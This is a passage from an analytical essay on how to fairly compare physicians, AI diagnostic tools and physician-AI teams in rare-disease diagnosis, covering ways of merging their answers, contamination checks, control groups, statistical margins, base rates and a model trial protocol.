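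Physicians who have met the patient may also notice bad input, such as a spoiled blood sample, a note that belongs to someone else or a question the patient misunderstood. Most of the studies in the table could not detect this advantage, because the physicians and the AI received the same prepared record. Researchers could test it by planting errors in records and giving only the physicians access to the patient.

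Noticing bad output is a different skill, and the evidence for it is less encouraging. Yu and colleagues found that when o1 gave misleading answers about rare blood diseases, physicians' accuracy often stayed the same or fell. Together with the planted-error experiments, this suggests that a physician's approval is a weak safeguard if the physician has no information beyond what the AI used.

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. Accuracy scores don't determine who should answer for a mistake, but the need for a responsible person doesn't by itself require that person to reconsider every diagnosis. A hospital could take responsibility for an AI's overall performance, much as it does for its laboratory equipment, although current rules on liability and payment mostly assume a supervising clinician. Making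 physicians answerable for decisions they are unlikely to improve would also be a poor way to protect them or their patients.

Accuracy studies also don't measure what patients want. Whyte's question about chest pain is about what patients would accept. Surveys could answer it, as could trials that offered patients a choice. The answer may depend on the situation. Someone who has waited six years for a diagnosis might welcome an AI's opinion but refuse one in an emergency.

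Accuracy studies also don't show whether patients' health improves. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues in reply to the *JAMA* article that medicine has often improved something measurable without improving care. Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The objection applies equally to physicians working with AI, whose higher scores may not help patients either. A physician working with AI could also make more mistakes than AI alone and still do less harm, if the physician caught the ones that would have led to dangerous treatment. The formula and most of the scores in the table count all mistakes equally.

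*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between physicians with AI and physicians alone, because regulations require human oversight. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool under current rules. Emanuel and colleagues dispute whether those rules are good, and this comparison can't settle that. Defending the rules on grounds of accuracy also requires the score for AI alone.

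### Other ways to combine physicians and AI

Both sides mostly discuss a physician who sees the AI's answer and can accept or reject it. More than 95% of the human-AI systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis worked roughly this way, with a person making the final decision. There are at least three alternatives to this arrangement.

Researchers who merge the AI's and physicians' answers by rule can set the weights from past results. If the AI becomes much more accurate, they can give its answers more weight, or even all of it. A well-set rule should therefore rarely do much worse than the AI on cases like those used to set it, but a physician may keep overruling an AI that has improved.

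PhenoBrain's merged lists had the largest lead over AI alone in the table, at 18 points. However, the merging was simulated, and PhenoBrain was the least accurate AI in the table. The gain would probably shrink with a better AI, as it did for the best model in Zöller and colleagues' study. According to the Max Planck Society, groups of several people and several models did best in that study. Having several physicians assess each patient would be expensive, but perhaps not compared with sending a patient to one specialist after another for years.

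Merging also has a practical drawback, because physicians have to commit to their own list before they see the AI's and then accept a result that may contradict them. If they can overrule the merged list, their changes can again lower accuracy.

Sending each case to either the AI or a physician, according to predicted reliability, avoids unnecessary changes to the AI's answers, but it raises accuracy only if physicians do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Suppose that over 100 cases an AI gets 70 right and physicians get 50, and that a program sends the 20 cases where the AI seems least reliable to physicians, who get 10 of them right. If the AI would have got only six of those 20 right, the total rises to 74. If it would have got 12 right, the total falls to 68, even though the AI is less accurate on those 20 cases than on the rest.

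PhenoBrain's results include such cases, since it did not beat specialists on six of the 16 diseases by top-3 recall. But sending only the cardiology cases to physicians would have scored well below merging, as calculated earlier, because sending a case to one side discards what the other could have contributed.

A program could also use the type of disease. RareSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy exceeded 80% for rare cancers and rheumatological diseases but was 28.6% for rare immune diseases. The type isn't certain before diagnosis, but the symptoms or the hospital department may suggest it. Physicians may also find rare immune diseases hard to diagnose, and Yang and colleagues did not report physicians' scores for them.

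Whether a model gives the same answer each time is another possible signal, but it could have misled a hospital diagnosing rare blood diseases. Yu and colleagues ran each model five times per case and found that higher accuracy often came with less stable rankings. They measured the stability of the whole list of ten answers, so the stability of the first answer alone might be a better guide.

Reliability also varies between hospitals. RaDaR's top-5 recall was 84% at Xijing Hospital in China but 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. So a hospital would need to check the rule on its own patients, which is hard when it sees only a few people with each disease.

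**Dividing the work** means giving the physician and the AI different parts of the task instead of having both produce a complete answer. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this but found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so there is very little evidence for or against the approach.

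Rare-disease diagnosis seems well suited to dividing the work between physician and AI, because a test can often settle the question. The physician could examine the patient and record the findings, the AI could list five possible diseases, and the physician could then choose the tests that best tell them apart. DeepRare ranked the right disease second to fifth in 14% of the cases in its comparison with physicians. For those patients, the right test could identify the disease without anyone deciding whether to trust DeepRare's first choice. Physicians would still have to decide which tests were worth the cost and risk, and to look beyond the list if the results were negative because the right disease wasn't on it.

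## How to design a fair comparison

A study's design can decide whether physicians or AI score higher. Some design choices have an obvious right answer, such as scoring both by the same rule. Others depend on the study's purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI can replace a referral needs a study with different physicians and patients from one that wants help with cases its specialists have failed to solve.

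### Giving both sides the same task

Physicians and AI should normally work from the same information, in roughly the form a clinic would have it. In the DeepRare comparison, both received the same HPO terms, but far less information than a specialist would normally have. In the PhenoBrain study, physicians could see figures and tables that the program could not process. This difference can be reasonable if the hospital's AI would also receive only text, but the study is then comparing two ways of working and can't show which side reasons better from the same facts.

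Reference tools also seem to matter. In the MAI-DxO study, the scores of general physicians with and without them differed by 14 points. Unaided physicians should have whatever tools they use at work, except language models. Researchers also have to block the AI-written summaries that some search engines put above their results.

The answer format can change the ranking too. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis. If a study scores lists, both sides should give lists of the same length. The top-10 comparison in the PhenoBrain study didn't meet this condition. If a physician won't list five diagnoses, researchers can count only as many of the AI's answers as the physician gave.

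A fair study compares the AI with whoever would otherwise make the diagnosis. For a patient who hasn't yet been referred, that is a generalist, as in the MAI-DxO study. After referral it is a specialist, as in the PhenoBrain and DeepRare studies. For patients whom specialists have failed to diagnose, it is a team from several fields, like the conference in Bonn. It takes less work to use the conclusions that physicians reached at the time. VUMC's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a study that compared language models with past clinical review of patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for unsolved cases. Such a comparison can favour the AI, because a current model may have been trained on papers published after the physicians reviewed the patient.

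Finally, graders should apply the same scoring rule to every answer without knowing who gave it. In the first GPT-4 trial, graders received the AI's and physicians' answers mixed together. Li and colleagues also hid physicians' seniority, in case graders were more lenient with senior colleagues. Graders may still recognise an AI by its long, fluent answers, so it helps to show them only the disease names.

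Researchers need to decide in advance how to score near misses and how to check the reference diagnosis, which can be wrong. When researchers at Boston Children's Hospital tested an OpenAI model on 20 solved cases, it seemed to get 19 right. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Catherine Brownstein, one of the researchers, explains that they rechecked the twentieth case and found that the patient had two genetic conditions. The model had named both, but the researchers had known about only one. They were right to correct the reference diagnosis, but rechecking only an AI's apparent errors can raise its score but not lower it. A fair recheck would also include cases the AI got right and cases the physicians got wrong.

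### Checking for contamination

The surest protection against contamination is to use unpublished cases, like the six in the first GPT-4 trial. Researchers who send such cases to a commercial model also need the company's assurance that it won't train on them. Otherwise the cases may be useless for testing its next model.

Cases dated after a model's training data ended offer similar protection, and the MAI-DxO study used 56 of them. But new cases may be harder or easier than old ones, so a change in the AI's score is hard to interpret without a comparison, which physicians' scores on the same cases can provide. Suppose an AI falls from 80% on old cases to 68% on new ones, while physicians fall from 40% to 36%. The new cases are probably a little harder, which might explain about four points of the AI's drop, and memory of the old cases is a plausible cause of the other eight.

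Researchers can rewrite published cases, changing the patient's age, the wording and the order of events but not the diagnosis. If the model's accuracy drops sharply on the rewritten cases, it may have recognised the original text. If the AI can search the web, researchers should also read its search logs to see whether it found the published cases.

None of these checks should penalise a model for having read about the disease. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) mentions a muscle disease with only 60 patients described in published reports. Any new patient will resemble some of those 60, and a specialist would have learned about the disease from the same reports.

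Tuning a prompt on the test cases causes a similar problem, even if the training data isn't contaminated. The Boston researchers refined their prompt on solved cases, where the model eventually gave the right gene and variant twice in a row for 48 of 51 mixed cases. Its accuracy on new patients would probably be lower, because the researchers had used such cases to correct the model's mistakes.

### Why a second reading needs a control group

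In many studies, physicians diagnose a case, see the AI's answer and then diagnose it again. The 2026 ALLIANCE trial shows how misleading an improvement in the second diagnosis can be without a control group.

The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that received European certification as a medical product in March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatology specialists. Each diagnosed three patients from published case reports. The diseases were Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which inflames the skin and muscles; and familial Mediterranean fever, which causes repeated attacks of fever and pain.

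The researchers randomly assigned physicians to use Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. The control group could use anything except language models, according to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations. The physicians' scores before they received help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | Usual resources | With Prof. Valmed | Prof. Valmed alone |
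|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 23.3% | 22.2% | |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis among three, after help | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds | |

Physicians using Prof. Valmed improved by 11 percentage points, but the control group improved by almost 12. Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have looked like a benefit of the AI. The percentages are consistent with correct answers rising from 28 to 42 in each group, if 42 physicians used Prof. Valmed and 40 did not.

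The simplest fair design is for physicians to see different cases with and without the AI. If they see the same cases twice, a washout period, a gap long enough for them to forget the cases, reduces the effect of memory, but they still get a second attempt. In the orthopaedic study, physicians did both readings on the same day, and there was no control group.

Prof. Valmed saved time, and the ten-point difference in the three-diagnosis score could be a real benefit that the trial was too small to confirm (p = 0.29). Physicians were overconfident. With Prof. Valmed, their confidence averaged 57%, but only a third of their first diagnoses were right. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so this trial, unlike the RaDaR trial, gives no reason to blame the AI for the overconfidence.

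### Why the AI needs its own score on the same cases

The last column of the table changes how to read the ALLIANCE result. In the orthopaedic study, physicians failed to use a lot of correct advice. In ALLIANCE they had much less to use, because Prof. Valmed's own first diagnosis was right only a third of the time. An exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance on the AI and little under-reliance, which fits with physicians scoring the same as the AI. Without the AI-alone score, the trial's main result would look the same whether physicians had ignored good advice or accepted poor advice.

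A medical-student trial by some of the same researchers had a different outcome. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, report that students with a language model outperformed both students using conventional resources and the model alone. Students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it, whereas the ALLIANCE physicians took less than half as long with AI as without it. Perhaps the students improved on the model because they spent the extra time checking its answers, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

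A fair comparison needs an AI-alone score, which the RaDaR trial lacks. That score should come from the same version of the AI that physicians used, with the same cases, answer format and graders. If physicians write their own prompts, researchers should also score the AI's responses to each of them, because the AI may do much better with careful prompts than with the physicians' own. This may have happened in the first GPT-4 trial.

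### Physicians and cases are both samples

A study's uncertainty depends on the number of physicians, the number of cases and the total number of readings, where one reading is one physician diagnosing one case. The ALLIANCE trial had 82 physicians but only three cases. If Prof. Valmed happened to be bad at diagnosing two of those diseases, recruiting more physicians would not reveal it.

To compare physicians using AI with the AI alone, give each reading +1 if only the physician was right, −1 if only the AI was right and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy. If $J$ physicians diagnose $I$ cases in $N$ readings, with the cases spread evenly among them, the standard error of the average is roughly

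$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_P^2}{J} + \frac{s_C^2}{I} + \frac{s_E^2}{N}}$$

Here $s_P^2$ is the variation between physicians, $s_C^2$ is the variation between cases, and $s_E^2$ is all remaining variation. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

Suppose exactly one of the two is right in a quarter of readings, which makes the total variation about 0.25. Suppose also that 0.01 of this is between physicians, 0.10 is between cases and 0.14 is the rest. Cases get a much larger share than physicians because answers in the orthopaedic study varied far more between cases. With these assumed values, studies of three familiar sizes would have the following margins of error:

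| Same size as | Physicians | Cases each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior group, RareSeek-R1 | 3 | 110 | ±13 points |
| Prof. Valmed group, ALLIANCE | 42 | 3 | ±36 points |
| Orthopaedic study | 42 | 40 | ±10 points |

These margins are illustrative, and the studies' actual confidence intervals would depend on their data. With only three physicians or three cases, the true margin would be even wider. But treating the orthopaedic physicians' 1,680 readings as independent observations would give a margin of only 2.4 points, about a quarter of the correct margin under these assumptions. A mixed-effects model avoids this mistake by estimating the variation between physicians and between cases separately. Li and colleagues used one for their main analysis.

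### When most patients don't have the disease

Nearly all the rare-disease studies tested only patients with a rare disease. Always naming a rare disease would not lower an AI's score in these studies, but it would make the AI wrong for nearly every patient in a general clinic.

Take a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people, right at the European threshold. An AI flags 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 100,000 people, 50 have the disease and the AI flags 45 of them. Another 99,950 don't have it, and the AI wrongly flags 5% of them, or about 4,998. That makes 5,043 alarms, of which 45 are right:

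$$\frac{45}{45 + 4{,}998} \approx 0.9\%$$

A physician would have to follow up about 112 people to find one with the disease. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on who is tested, even if the AI's sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

| People tested | Share with the disease | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.05% | 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% |
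| Patients with suggestive symptoms | 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Specialist clinic | 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| Test set with only this disease | 100% | 90,000 | 0 | 100% |

In practice, specificity may also be lower in a specialist clinic, because the patients without the disease often have something similar.

For half of the alarms in the general population to be correct, the AI could raise only 45 false ones, which requires a specificity of about 99.95%. A program can get closer to this by flagging very few people. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes ThinkRare, which searches the records of children at a hospital in Ottawa for signs that they should see a rare-disease specialist. It has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a "70% success rate". If that means 70% of the children who had further tests were diagnosed, then about 30 were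 tested, out of the several hundred thousand who visit the hospital's clinics. That is an excellent yield, but such a selective program could be missing most of the children with a rare disease. To judge it, a hospital would need to know how many children ThinkRare flagged, how many of those were tested, and how many children with a rare disease it missed.

A study can account for the low base rate of rare diseases by recruiting consecutive patients from the clinic where physicians would use the AI. Most of them won't have a rare disease, so this may require thousands of patients. A smaller study can use equal numbers of patients with and without a rare disease, then weight the results to match the proportions in the clinic. The patients without a rare disease should have symptoms that make one plausible, because healthy volunteers would be too easy to rule out.

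Researchers should ask for the next test as well as the diagnosis, and count the tests that patients didn't need. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, physicians with AI correctly diagnose two more rare diseases than physicians without it, but order 50 more needless genetic tests and four more needless biopsies. That is 25 needless genetic tests and two needless biopsies for each extra diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and what can be done about it, but a hospital would at least know how many needless tests to expect for each extra diagnosis.

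### Patients whom specialists had not diagnosed

In June 2026, news reports described an AI that had found diagnoses for patients after years of uncertainty. Researchers had reviewed the genetic data of 376 patients and solved 18 cases, but the ABC News report reads as if they reviewed only 18 patients and solved every case.

The study, by researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI, appeared in *NEJM AI*. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) explains that the researchers used o3 Deep Research, a model that searches the literature and reasons about what it finds. For each case, the model received the patient's HPO terms, basic details such as age, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a filtered table of DNA variants. It proposed genetic explanations, with evidence for each. At least two members of the team reviewed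 every candidate. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed the variant and the clinical team told the family.

| Group | Cases reviewed | Confirmed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |
| All | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

One of the 18 was a woman whose muscles had begun to weaken when she was nine. She learned the cause, a rare muscle disease, about a week before her 28th birthday. In another case, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that part of the chromosome was missing. The deletion was not in the table of variants, but further sequencing confirmed it.

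Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, already made elsewhere but missing from the records the team reviewed. These diagnoses are good evidence that the model's suggestions can be right, since the team didn't know the answers. But only 11 diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases, were new.

The researchers did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused, and OpenAI does not report how many candidates specialists rejected. Alan Beggs, who directs the Boston centre, said at the OpenAI event that the model usually suggests between two and six candidates per case, and that "maybe none is the right answer". At that rate, specialists would have reviewed roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. Some of the unconfirmed candidates may still prove right, and the team is still investigating one variant as a possible cause of vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment.

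This may still be a very good use of specialists' time. Filtering a patient's genome by hand leaves thousands of variants, and Brownstein said it can take several hours to rule one out as the cause. ABC News reports that the AI helped specialists sift through the information in about six to ten minutes per case, but the researchers did not measure how much of the specialists' time it saved.

The study also had no control group. Some of the cases had gone years without a review, and researchers had linked more genes to diseases since then. Brownstein described some of the answers as "plain as day" once the model had pointed them out. A specialist with a current database might have found those without AI, just as the ALLIANCE physicians improved without Prof. Valmed. A fair test would randomly assign old cases to review with or without the model, give each group the same number of specialist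 hours, and compare the number of confirmed diagnoses. OpenAI calls for studies that compare AI-assisted review with standard practice and measure effort, false positives and cost.

### A trial in 13 Chinese hospitals

Peking Union Medical College Hospital plans a randomized crossover trial in which 150 physicians will each diagnose cases with and without an AI (NCT07625436, as republished by Syfrah, 2026). Physicians can use their normal resources alongside the AI in one condition, and medical databases and literature but no generative AI in the other. They have up to 60 minutes per case, and the main outcome is top-3 accuracy.

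Several of these choices address weaknesses in the earlier studies. The other 12 hospitals include ones in Lhasa, Xining and Wuhai, far from the big specialist centres, so the physicians in the comparison should be more like those who might benefit most from AI. The trial excludes physicians who have already seen any of the cases or who helped develop the AI. Assessors will not know which answers involved AI. The researchers will also score the quality of each physician's plan for further tests, which could reveal unnecessary testing.

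A crossover design removes much of the noise from differences between physicians, but a physician who uses the AI first may learn from it and do better afterwards without it. That would make the AI's benefit look smaller. Randomizing the order lets researchers check for this effect.

The trial's registration lists no AI-only arm. The researchers could easily add one by running the AI on the same cases. Otherwise, the trial will have the same gap as the RaDaR trial. Shuyang Zhang, this trial's principal investigator, is also one of the RaDaR trial's senior authors. As of June 2026, the trial was due to start on 20 June and finish collecting its main outcome on 1 December.

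### What the reporting guidelines require

STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for studies that measure the accuracy of a diagnostic AI. It extends the 2015 STARD checklist, which covers how researchers selected patients, how they established the reference diagnosis, whether the people judging the results were blinded, and how precise the estimates are. STARD-AI adds or changes 18 items, which cover where the data came from, how researchers divided it between training and testing, which version of the AI they used, and whether the AI works equally well for different groups of patients.

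DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early studies in which clinicians use an AI with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to report how they trained the users, how often users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the AI during the study. Most of the rare-disease studies left out the rate of agreement and the reasons for disagreement. If the orthopaedic study had recorded them, it could have shown why physicians rejected so many correct diagnoses.

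Both are rules for reporting, so a study can follow them perfectly and still be unfair. A comparison between an AI and generalists who aren't allowed to look anything up would satisfy STARD-AI as long as the researchers described it accurately. Readers could then see the problem, which they can't do with some existing papers.

### A model protocol

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether general physicians should use an AI before referring patients who might have a rare disease, and whether the AI would do better alone.

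**Cases.** The researchers collect 400 unpublished records from hospitals that supplied none of the AI's training data. All the records date from after that training ended. Half of the patients have a rare disease, with no more than three patients per disease, so that one confusing pair of diseases can't decide the result. The other half have similar symptoms but a more common condition. A decisive test or a year of follow-up establishes each reference diagnosis. The researchers cut off each record before the decisive test.

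The trial recruits 120 general physicians. Each diagnoses 20 different patients from a set of 400, ten with their usual references and ten with those references plus the AI. Five of each ten have a rare disease, but the physicians don't know the proportion. The researchers randomize which patients each physician sees with the AI, and whether they start with or without it. The AI also diagnoses all 400 patients without a physician. A formula, with its weights fixed on other cases, merges the AI's lists of diagnoses with those of the physicians who worked without it. The physicians don't have to read any extra cases for this comparison.

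For every patient, physicians give up to five diagnoses, their confidence and the next test they would order. They answer once from the record and again after using their references or the AI. With the first answers, researchers can count automation bias and under-reliance separately. Committing to an answer first may cause some anchoring, but the second GPT-4 trial found only a small overall difference between physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer and those who saw it first.

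For some patients, the researchers could then reveal a new test result that contradicts the AI. Spichak reports that a recent study by Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country suggests doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows it is wrong. Viñas told Spichak that AI errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome for patients with a rare disease is whether the first diagnosis is right. For patients without one, it is the number of needless genetic tests and invasive procedures. A panel that doesn't know who ordered the tests and procedures judges which were needless. It judges the AI's recommendations in the same way, because the AI alone can't order anything and would otherwise seem to do no harm. The researchers also report top-5 recall, confidence in wrong answers and time per case.

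**Sample size.** The 120 physicians would produce 600 AI-assisted readings of the 200 rare-disease cases. With the variation assumed earlier, the margin of error for the difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone would be about ±5.6 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points, but it would probably miss a difference of two to five points, like the one in the second GPT-4 trial.

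Doubling the number of physicians, which also doubles the readings, would reduce the margin of error only to about ±5.0 points. Doubling the rare-disease cases instead, with the same 600 readings spread over them, would reduce it to ±4.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the trial would need about 600 rare-disease cases and 300 physicians. No single hospital is likely to have that many suitable records, so the hospitals would realistically have to form a large collaboration or accept a less precise answer. If they want to show that physicians with AI are about as accurate as the AI alone, they also have to decide before the trial how large a gap they would ignore.

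The trial includes only 200 patients without a rare disease, which limits what it can show about harm. Even if the AI alone recommended no needless biopsies for them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Only a much larger study in working clinics could rule that out. It could randomly assign clinics to have the AI or not, follow every patient whether or not anyone suspected a rare disease, and record every test ordered and the time to a confirmed diagnosis.
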